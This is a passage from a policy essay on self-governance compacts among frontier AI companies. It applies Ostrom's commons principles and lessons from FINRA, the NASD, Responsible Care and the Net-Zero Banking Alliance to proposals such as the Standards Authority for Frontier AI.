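| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
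| Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

Every feature has at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones. Nested layers have the weakest support, and theirs is the only result that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The exact ranking of the features means little, though. The evidence on matching benefits to contributions comes from 22 cases, and coding one supporting case as contrary would have cut the ratio of supporting to contrary cases from 10 to about 6.

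A comparison of two forests in Nepal, described by Cox and colleagues, suggests that monitors should be accountable to the people who use the resource. In one forest, local households hired two guards, paid them from their own contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and the forest's users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were starting to overharvest the second forest.

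Penalties also need to be enforced, not just written into the rules. Three Indian forest communities all had rules that included graduated sanctions, but only the successful community applied them strictly.

Cox and colleagues split three of the principles in two. Clear boundaries became one principle about who may use the resource and another about the resource itself. Fit with local conditions now includes social as well as environmental conditions, and matching benefits to contributions is a separate principle. Monitoring was divided into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, and in both cases the monitors must be accountable to the users. In an AI compact, checking that each company ran its tests would count as monitoring the users, while monitoring the resource would mean tracking the danger itself, for instance by counting serious incidents across the industry.

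### Which combinations matter

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases to test whether the features depend on one another, which a separate count for each feature can't show. They also used a stricter definition of success, which required a community to avoid both damage to the resource and problems of conflict or trust. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones.

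The researchers then used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each feature as present or absent and looks for combinations associated with success. No single feature was enough for success. Successful communities usually had both limits that suited local conditions and benefits that matched contributions, while failed communities rarely had both. Adding graduated sanctions further raised the chance of success.

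Graduated sanctions look fairly weak when counted alone and much stronger when combined with other features. One plausible explanation is that a fine does little good if users think the rule is unfair, and even less if nobody detects the breach.

The best combination of features also varied with the resource. Monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation canals, which stay in one place, while clear membership mattered more for fish that move across open sea. AI development is also hard to watch from outside, so a compact may depend heavily on who belongs to it. This is a guess by analogy, and nobody has tested it on companies.

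These results are less secure than those of Cox and colleagues because only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every feature. For the other 42, Baggio and colleagues ran the analysis twice, first treating all features with missing data as absent and then treating them all as present. The general finding that features work together still held, but the specific combinations linked to success became less reliable. Information on graduated sanctions was missing for 12 of the 20 fisheries, so the finding about sanctions provides little evidence about fishing.

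### Why the field evidence may mislead

Both reviews depend on accounts that other people wrote for other purposes. When Baggio and colleagues compared their coding with the earlier coding of the same cases, they found enough disagreement to call for better guidelines. The researchers who scored the White House commitments had similar trouble, even though the documents they read were only a few years old.

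A correlation can also reflect reverse causation. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forest schemes in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villages tended to hire guards when their forests were already in trouble. Correlations can also make the features look more effective than they are, because people who trust one another may find it easier both to look after a forest and to set up monitors, penalties and meetings. The features would then be partly a sign of trust, and rivals who copied them wouldn't necessarily get the same results. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor made a related objection, arguing that Ostrom's successful cases were each a "community of mutually vulnerable actors" and that this explained why they could build such institutions at all.

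The cases also provide little evidence about new arrangements. *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* (Gari, Newton and colleagues, 2017) lists the performance of young institutions among the gaps in earlier reviews. An AI compact would be a young institution throughout the period that its drafters are likely to care about.

### Agreements and penalties in the laboratory

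Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide which features each group gets. The main series used the game described earlier, in which eight players divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that when players could neither talk nor punish, groups with 10 tokens per player achieved 37 percent of the maximum gain. Groups with 25 tokens per player, who had more tokens with which to overuse the resource, achieved minus 3 percent, slightly worse than if they had ignored it.

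*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared three changes to this game. Some groups could make agreements but not enforce them, some could impose penalties without talking first, and some could both make agreements and impose penalties.

In the version with penalties alone, players could pay a fee to fine another player. They did so often, although standard theory predicted that nobody would, since the payer alone bears the fee while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour. The fines raised the group's gross earnings, but Ostrom reports that the cost of punishment left players substantially worse off overall. Most fines hit people who had overused the resource, but a few looked like revenge by players who had been fined.

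Groups that could talk first and then decide whether to adopt a penalty system did far better. Those that adopted one earned 90 percent of the maximum even after paying the few fines they imposed, the best result in the series. This result calls for some caution because the groups chose their penalties, and more cooperative groups may have been more likely to adopt them. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar advantage for talking in a computer simulation where players controlled figures on a screen.

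Safety testing resembles a public-goods game more than a shared pasture, because one company pays for a test and everyone benefits. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and each token contributed to a common fund returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Each contributed token loses its contributor 0.6 tokens but gains the group 0.6. If all four players contribute all their tokens, each ends with 32 instead of 20. In simple repeated games of this type, players start by contributing more than the theoretical prediction of zero, and their contributions then fall towards it. Good behaviour in the first year or two of a pledge is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will last.

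Public-goods games with punishment have produced similar results. Ostrom cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi (1986) and by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which players paid to punish others, mostly low contributors. Here too, punishment is worthwhile only if the gain from better behaviour covers its cost.

Rules imposed from outside can limit overuse less than letting people talk to each other. Ostrom describes a forest-harvesting game that Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran with villagers in Colombia. In five villages, the players could talk. In five others, a new regulation limited harvesting to the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty that the other players never saw. The villagers under the regulation harvested more than those who could talk. With inspections that rare, a penalty would have to exceed 16 times the gain from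 cheating to deter someone who cared only about money.

The experiment compares a weakly enforced rule with talking, so it doesn't by itself show that the rule was worse than having no rule. But Ostrom cites other studies in which outside regulation crowded out voluntary cooperation.

In one case, behavior in such games predicted real conduct. Fishers on a Brazilian lake who contributed more in a public-goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. This supports using the games to measure individual people, but a company's decisions also depend on its investors and its managers' incentives, which these experiments didn't include.

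### From villages to AI companies

Cox and colleagues analysed no large systems outside local communities, and they say they can't answer empirically whether the principles scale up. But they think it plausible that proportional costs and benefits, dispute settlement, nested layers and a say in the rules would carry over. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts the principles to firms that employ AI agents, but mainly by building a mathematical theory. The case for applying the principles to a compact among AI companies has to be made separately for each condition.

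The small number of companies helps in some ways. In the earlier example of five equal companies, a company that skips a test saves 10 and bears 6 of the 30 in added harm. With three companies it would bear 10 and break even, and with two it would bear 15 and have reason to test even without a compact. A few companies can also meet as easily as eight players in a laboratory. But a compact that expels a leading AI company loses control over much of the danger, whereas a village of forty households can expel one and carry on. Harré adds a theoretical worry that competition within a group can favour selfish behaviour, while competition between groups often favours cooperation. Frontier AI companies are close to a single group, so a well-governed group has few others to outcompete.

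Hidden actions are a serious obstacle to applying these findings to frontier AI. A farmer at the tail of a canal can look upstream to see why the water has stopped. In the laboratory, players learned the group's total after each round, so they knew at once that somebody had broken an agreement and could scold the unknown culprit. When an AI developer skips a safety test, its rivals get no such signal. If the model turns out to be harmless, they may never learn that the test was skipped.

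AI also changes much faster than the settings in most of the field cases. Irrigators can learn over many seasons which rules of thumb work, but Ostrom warns that such rules may work poorly during rapid change or sudden shocks. Cox and colleagues report that some communities that had long managed a resource well struggled once new markets reached them. Rules that have lasted for centuries on a canal may therefore not suit an AI compact, because they may depend on conditions that change slowly.

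The possibility of a single decisive winner weakens the main reason for restraint, which is that the parties will meet again. Suppose a company can gain g once by breaking the compact, which then collapses, and that an intact compact is worth b to the company in each later period. If q is the chance that the contest continues from one period to the next, the company does better to keep its word when

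b × q / (1 − q) > g

With b at 10 and g at 30, a 90 percent chance of continuation makes the compact worth 90, which is more than g, so the company keeps it. At 50 percent the compact is worth 10, which is less than g, so the company breaks it. Nobody knows whether AI development will have a decisive winner, but the company's belief about this is enough to change its choice.

Cox and colleagues found several studies suggesting that users cooperate less when they depend less on the resource. AI companies may cooperate less too, because they would bear only part of the damage from an accident and outsiders would bear the rest. Accountable monitors, the best-supported feature in the table, would also have to change. The closest equivalent for AI is monitors who answer to the people an accident could hurt, which none of the field cases tested.

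Research on shared harms offers limited help. Zhou and Ianchenko studied two cases, Linux and electronic waste. Linux is a poor match for AI because reviewers can reject faulty code before it enters the system, while AI companies can release models without a rival's consent. Electronic waste is a closer match because rich countries often export the harm to poorer ones. Although 191 nations have ratified a treaty restricting that trade, the world produced an estimated 62 million tons of electronic waste in 2022, and the total is rising. Zhou and Ianchenko particularly recommend nested layers, the feature with the weakest support in research on shared resources. Layers may matter more when harm crosses borders, but two cases are too few to establish this.

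Even "shared harm" may be too broad a category. Cox and colleagues note that tradable permits limited sulphur dioxide from American power plants but may work less well for carbon dioxide, although both are air pollutants. Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to AI differently, treating data, computing power and models as resources that communities could manage together. That may be a good way to share them, but it does not explain how competing companies would limit a danger.

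Finally, self-governance usually improves through mistakes. Ostrom argues that every rule change is an experiment with some chance of failing. Many communities can try different rules in parallel and adopt the ones that work, as long as a failure in one place leaves the others intact. Because the harm from a severe AI accident might spread, there is reason to apply graduated sanctions to early breaches, such as a late report or a missed test, well before anything goes wrong. There is also reason to penalise a grave first offence heavily, which graduated sanctions allow because penalties can rise with seriousness as well as repetition.

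### Predictions for an AI compact

Despite these differences, the evidence supports some rough forecasts. Adding an auditor to an otherwise unchanged pledge will probably achieve little, because single features rarely distinguished successful schemes from failed ones. Penalties that companies design together should work better than fines that each can impose on the others at will. A rule imposed from outside with few inspections may do worse than either. Companies are also likely to resent a compact that places very different burdens on them for similar benefits, and some may leave.

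This evidence doesn't give a probability that a compact will last. The 27 successes in 28 cases come mostly from small communities that researchers chose to study, so they don't imply a 96 percent chance of success for AI companies that appoint accountable monitors. The studies also don't show how large a fine should be or how quickly a compact should revise its tests.

How long an arrangement lasts is also a poor measure of its success when outsiders bear the harm. A village that overuses its forest eventually runs out of wood, so its members will notice if their arrangement fails. AI companies could keep a compact going for decades because it requires little of them. Evaluators would have to measure how much danger the companies' models still pose, as well as how many members remain.

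## Roles: who sets, checks and enforces the standards

How strict a compact's standards are depends partly on who writes them. Position rules create the roles in a compact, which needs at least five: a rule-maker who writes the standards, regulated members who have to meet them, a monitor who checks whether they do, a judge who decides whether a particular case was a breach, and an enforcer who imposes the penalty.

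A company can defeat a rule by controlling any one of these roles, even if honest outsiders fill the others. Suppose a compact adopts the 20 percent limit from the earlier volunteer test example, and a company's new model scores 30 percent. If the company writes the rules, it can raise the limit to 40 percent. If it monitors itself, it can repeat the test with weaker volunteers until the score drops below 20. If it judges its own compliance, it can decide that selling the model to selected customers was a "preview". If it enforces the rules, it can admit the breach and waive the fine.

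Combining roles does less damage when the regulated company holds none of them. On a canal shared by forty households, for example, a guard who catches a household taking water could also collect the day's labour it owes as a penalty, since the households can hardly afford to pay a different person for each job. Even then, people who wrote a test may be slow to admit that it no longer suits newer models, and an investigator who also judges the case may have decided it before the hearing.

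### How FINRA combines the roles

The main American proposals for an AI regulator since July 2026 borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and 630,000 registered representatives and is funded by membership fees, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*.

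FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and enforces its own rules and federal securities law. It can fine or suspend members, or expel them (Cato Institute, 2026). Because membership is compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public, expulsion can put a firm out of business.

FINRA is rule-maker, monitor, first judge and enforcer. Its main outside check is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also punish FINRA for failing to enforce the rules.

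FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. Some accounts give 12 public seats. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows a board of up to 25, with any extra seats going to the public. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the others from candidates chosen by its nominating committee.

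Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board by only one. If all 22 governors vote, the industry governors need just two more votes for a majority. The chair is an executive of the brokerage Raymond James, and two of the public governors formerly held senior posts at Piper Sandler and Morgan Stanley. FINRA presumably wants them partly for their experience, and past employment doesn't prove bias. But a rule against current business ties does little about habits of thought that people bring from a previous employer.

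### How the NASD failed to police its dealers

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had the same supervisor and still failed at its central task. Founded in 1939, it came to both run the Nasdaq stock market and police the dealers who traded there. These dealers, called market makers, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, and profited from the gap.

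In its report on the NASD and Nasdaq, the SEC (1996) found that dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar but widely followed a convention of quoting many shares only in even eighths, or quarters. This raised the smallest possible gap between their buying and selling prices from 12.5 cents to 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the smallest gap would lose $250 instead of $125.

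Dealers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment or found that others would not trade with them. Dealers could see one another's quotes, so they could spot breaches immediately, and some punished them without a written rule. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. By Ostrom's criteria this was fairly effective self-governance, but it benefited the dealers at investors' expense.

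Dealers followed the NASD's official rules less consistently. Many refused to trade at prices they had displayed, or reported their trades late. By 1990 the NASD knew of facts pointing to the pricing convention, but it failed to investigate properly. The SEC also found that dealers had undue influence over the NASD's disciplinary and regulatory work, which in effect gave them a part in monitoring and judging their own conduct.

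The SEC had authority over the NASD throughout but was slow to use it. It censured the association in August 1996, after a 19-month investigation, although a newspaper series had already described the dealers' conduct in October 1994, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* recounts. Dealers had to display their quotes, so an outsider could notice that quotes in odd eighths of a dollar were missing, whereas a skipped safety test leaves no comparable public evidence.

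The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It gave its board a non-industry majority and moved regulation and the running of the market into separate subsidiaries, each with equal numbers of industry and non-industry directors. It began adding hearing officers to its disciplinary process. It authorised $25 million to improve surveillance and enforcement, and committed another $75 million over five years. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

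The SEC wrote its report before most of these changes could take effect, so the report is better evidence about why the NASD failed than about whether the remedies worked.

### Hassabis's proposal and the federal plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

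At first, companies would voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets only a maximum, so a company that shared its model two days before launch would apparently comply. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger were serious enough.

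Hassabis expects companies to help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. This would gradually remove the regulated companies from part of the rule-making. The proposal does not say who would judge a company's claim that its model had failed unfairly.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. The administration's plan was closer to Hassabis's. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, though its funding and tests were still unclear. Thomas points out that the SEC lacks the technical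 expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, so it would struggle to tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to President Trump about the plan by phone in the week of 17 August. Anonymous sources gave two accounts of what he said. A senior White House official said that he objected to the regulator. Another person said that Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) also relays this second account. Meta declined to comment. Asking for light-touch appointees might have been as effective as objecting to the regulator, since its powers matter little if the people appointed to it don't want to use them.

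White House officials were also considering a voluntary ratings scheme modelled on the film industry's, which Trump's adviser David Sacks favoured. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both options were industry-run. A draft executive order for the FINRA-style body then stalled. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and says the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

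### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

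The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could fill many of the gaps in the White House and Seoul texts. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models. It had not settled the membership rules either. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

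*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the Authority. The Accord requires them to hire external auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose those auditors before the Authority can certify any.

The table shows who would fill each role.

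| Role | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | FINRA, under SEC review | The new body, at first in consultation with companies | The Authority |
| Regulated member | Most firms that sell securities to the public | Developers whose models pass capability benchmarks | Undecided |
| Monitor | FINRA, with the SEC above it | The new body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps also the Authority |
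| Judge | FINRA, then the SEC and the courts | Unstated | Unstated |
| Enforcer | FINRA and the SEC | Unstated, though failing models would eventually stay off the US market | Unstated |

The Authority would also lack two features that give FINRA much of its force. A broker expelled from FINRA loses access to the brokerage business, while a company that left the Authority could go on selling its models. And no agency would oversee the Authority, as the SEC oversees FINRA, and step in if it stopped enforcing its own rules. Even with SEC oversight, the NASD neglected its rules for years.

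### Separating the functions and the money

The Cato Institute warns that proposals for an AI version of FINRA often bundle rule-making, auditing, investigation, adjudication and enforcement under one appealing label. The most detailed scheme for dividing up the early stages comes from a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want three functions to have separate structures and separate money:

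- **Specifications**, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested", would get no industry money at all.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning the shared tools for running tests, could take industry money and engineers.
- **Evaluation** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. Their example pairs RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit.

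Under this arrangement, a company that cut its funding could delay a test but would have less leverage over the pass mark. The article doesn't identify who would provide neutral funding for writing the specifications. This is probably a smaller problem than it would be for testing, because a committee that writes standards costs far less than the computing power needed to apply them.

Specifications and infrastructure are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Engineers who set the testing software to stop after one attempt would make the model look much safer without changing the written threshold. The people who write the specifications would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the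 tools the model may use and the time it gets.

Nguyen and colleagues also list independence and access among five questions that the FINRA-style proposals leave open. Their closest comparison for independence is the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that seats for the public are enough, because the interests of the people who hold them can drift towards the industry's.

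Even an evaluator with no ties to the industry can examine only what a company shows it. As of July 2026, companies generally granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. This would stop a company from quietly withdrawing access to its models while still paying and taking credit for it.

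They also raise questions about secrecy, legitimacy and measurement. A body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies. Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that American companies fund. The science of testing is too immature for a pass to mean much on its own, so the article recommends certifying a company's continuing processes rather than one model on one day.

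### Expertise and capture

The main arguments for involving industry are knowledge, speed and money. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress does not in practice let civil servants earn that much. Company engineers also know which tests have become too easy for their models, sometimes months before anyone outside does. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an industry-funded body could pay for evaluators without waiting for Congress to approve the money.

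Thomas also expects members to want enforcement against their rivals, since any given rule burdens some companies more than others. But the NASD's record suggests that members may not want it when a practice benefits all of them. Congress and the SEC had relied on competition among the NASD's dealers to keep the market honest, but the dealers all profited from wide gaps between buying and selling prices. AI companies would probably report a rival that skipped a test they had paid to run, but they have much less reason to complain about a test so easy that every model passes.

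Capture may also be easier in AI because there are so few companies. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so most firms' fees hardly matter to its budget. If three AI companies split the Authority's costs equally, any one of them could threaten to leave and take a third of the budget with it. Thomas would instead fund the Authority through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. That seems better than direct contributions, though it would require a law.

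Under a federal agency like the one Amodei wanted, members would no longer enforce the standards, but enforcement would be more exposed to politics. Thomas argues that a private board offers better protection from political pressure because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA's officials enforce federal law without the constitutionally required appointment. If courts agreed, a government agency might have to take over more of the enforcement.

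Industry knowledge is much more useful for writing and running tests than for ruling on breaches. Designing a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and running it well, requires people who know how the models behave, but deciding whether a company missed a deadline or whether a score of 30 exceeds a limit of 20 does not. Company engineers could therefore advise on standards and build testing tools but have no vote on breaches or penalties. Thomas proposes a similar division within the body, separating enforcement staff from the staff who design the tests. Thomas would also let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one.

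The first board is especially hard to choose because there are no sitting independent governors to help. Thomas would have a statute name the first independent governors or create a mixed committee to select them. The companies' working group was itself discussing candidates to lead the Standards Authority, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes. 李 reports that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Well-respected people might well resist pressure from the companies, but they would be better able to do so if the companies could not also remove them.

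## Membership: who may join, who stays out and who leaves

A company that expects a strict judge can refuse to join a compact, or join and leave when a ruling goes against it. Boundary rules govern these choices. An entry test determines who may join and sometimes who must. Members have continuing duties, such as paying fees and reporting test results. Expulsion rules set the grounds on which other members can remove a company, and exit rules set how much notice a departing company must give and what it still owes.

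### Why strict clubs stay small

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analyse voluntary programmes as clubs. Members share the club's good name, which non-members can't use. The name may attract customers, improve relations with regulators or earn a firm the benefit of the doubt after an accident. A firm joins when

v > c

where v is the value of the club's name to that firm and c is the cost of meeting the club's standards, including any fees.

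Suppose a strict standard would cost the first of ten firms 2 million dollars a year, the second 4 million, and so on up to 20 million for the tenth. If the club's name is worth 9 million a year to each firm, four of them join. A lax standard costs each firm a tenth as much, so at most 2 million. If the lax club's less impressive name is still worth 3 million to each firm, all ten join. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a club achieves much. The strict club may also achieve little, since its four members are the firms with the lowest costs, perhaps because they already met most of the standard.

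This calculation assumes that members meet the standard. If nobody checks, a firm that intends to ignore the standard pays only the fee, and the firms with the worst records may gain most from the club's name. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme with weak entry rules tends to attract the firms that least deserve its good name. Once outsiders notice, v falls for every member, and the better firms have less reason to stay. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after entry, when a firm that feels protected by the club's name reduces its efforts.

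### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careless company's accident could also harm careful companies.

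The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it. The codes required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not set any level of pollution, so a company could arguably meet the requirement by using less office paper.

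Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant knew how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board decided to give the names of the slowest companies to one of its committees, whose members and staff urged those companies to do more. Some of the companies reportedly resigned from the association instead.

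### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants above a certain size must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and rated a plant as dirty if it emitted more.

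Members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than their peers. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, which removes fixed differences between firms. In that analysis the effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms had joined or left. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

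The evidence of adverse selection is ambiguous because most of the 1990 members had presumably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, for other reasons such as lobbying. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join between 1991 and 1996 or that clean ones left. The data are consistent with the program attracting polluters, but also with the association's members having been large polluters all along. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

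The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that this may be because the programme turned the attention of activists and regulators towards the firms outside it.

Comparing members with non-members can make a programme look worse than it is if firms that find pollution hard to cut join to learn from others, or better if firms that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the credit. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to avoid this problem by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. Suppose regulators force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care now costs the company less, so it joins, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member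 for reasons unrelated to that plant. They used such differences to estimate how membership affected a plant's pollution. The method fails if the company applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana.

Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of similar non-member plants. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so this increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

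The large difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the data and method. Both versions used the number of employees as a stand-in for output, so a plant that produced more with the same staff would look dirtier. But neither found the reduction in average pollution that the programme was supposed to bring.

The codes covered more than toxic emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized firms, all of which had begun auditing the companies that transported their chemicals. The programme seems to have changed how members treated their business partners more than how they ran their own plants.

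Both sets of emissions data end before the association required outside certification. From 1994 members could choose to have a team of industry managers and outsiders verify their management systems, and about half had done so by July 2000. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who saw the report. In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association had also introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. These studies are therefore evidence against a club with self-assessment and no expulsions, but they don't show how well the reformed programme worked.

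### Expulsion among chemical distributors

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members sell and deliver what the manufacturers make, adopted its own code in 1991 and did expel members. Nash reports that it suspended several companies for missing the first self-assessment deadline in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker, as it required. It expelled another nine for refusing on-site audits, which it made compulsory in 1998.

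The association ended these twelve memberships because the companies refused to be audited, not because an auditor found them polluting. Refusals are much easier to judge, since the association only has to establish whether a company let the auditor in, while a dispute over whether its practices were good enough could last for months. An AI compact could likewise start by expelling companies that refuse an agreed test, which requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is.

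The distributors could be strict because membership was valuable to them. Chemical manufacturers were already auditing distributors under Responsible Care, and a few had stopped using those that fell short. A single recognised audit spared distributors a different one from each supplier. The nearest equivalent for AI would be cloud providers, insurers or large customers that preferred to deal with members of a compact.

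In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes and found that adverse selection was less of a problem where the association was prepared to expel members. Club theory predicts this, but four programmes is a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides expulsion. None of these studies measured whether the distributors' stricter code reduced pollution.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

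In April 2021, 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations support. They promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investments into line with net zero by 2050. Under the alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), any bank could join by signing the commitment and paying an annual fee. New members then had 18 months to set their first targets for 2030 or sooner, and 36 months to set targets for all or most of the high-emitting sectors.

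The alliance had graduated penalties on paper. Its secretariat reviewed each bank's public reports, and a bank that fell short had to agree on a plan to correct the problem. If it still fell short, a steering group of twelve banks and one UN representative could declare it "inactive" for up to six months or remove it. But a bank could leave with only a week's notice. UNEP FI, the UN body that ran the secretariat, also stated that the reviews did "not constitute assurance" and encouraged banks to obtain that elsewhere.

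By 2024, the alliance had grown to more than 140 banks with $74 trillion in assets, but it was already worried about losing some of them. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) reported that the alliance proposed more disclosure without requiring banks to coordinate their actions, as a compromise to keep members.

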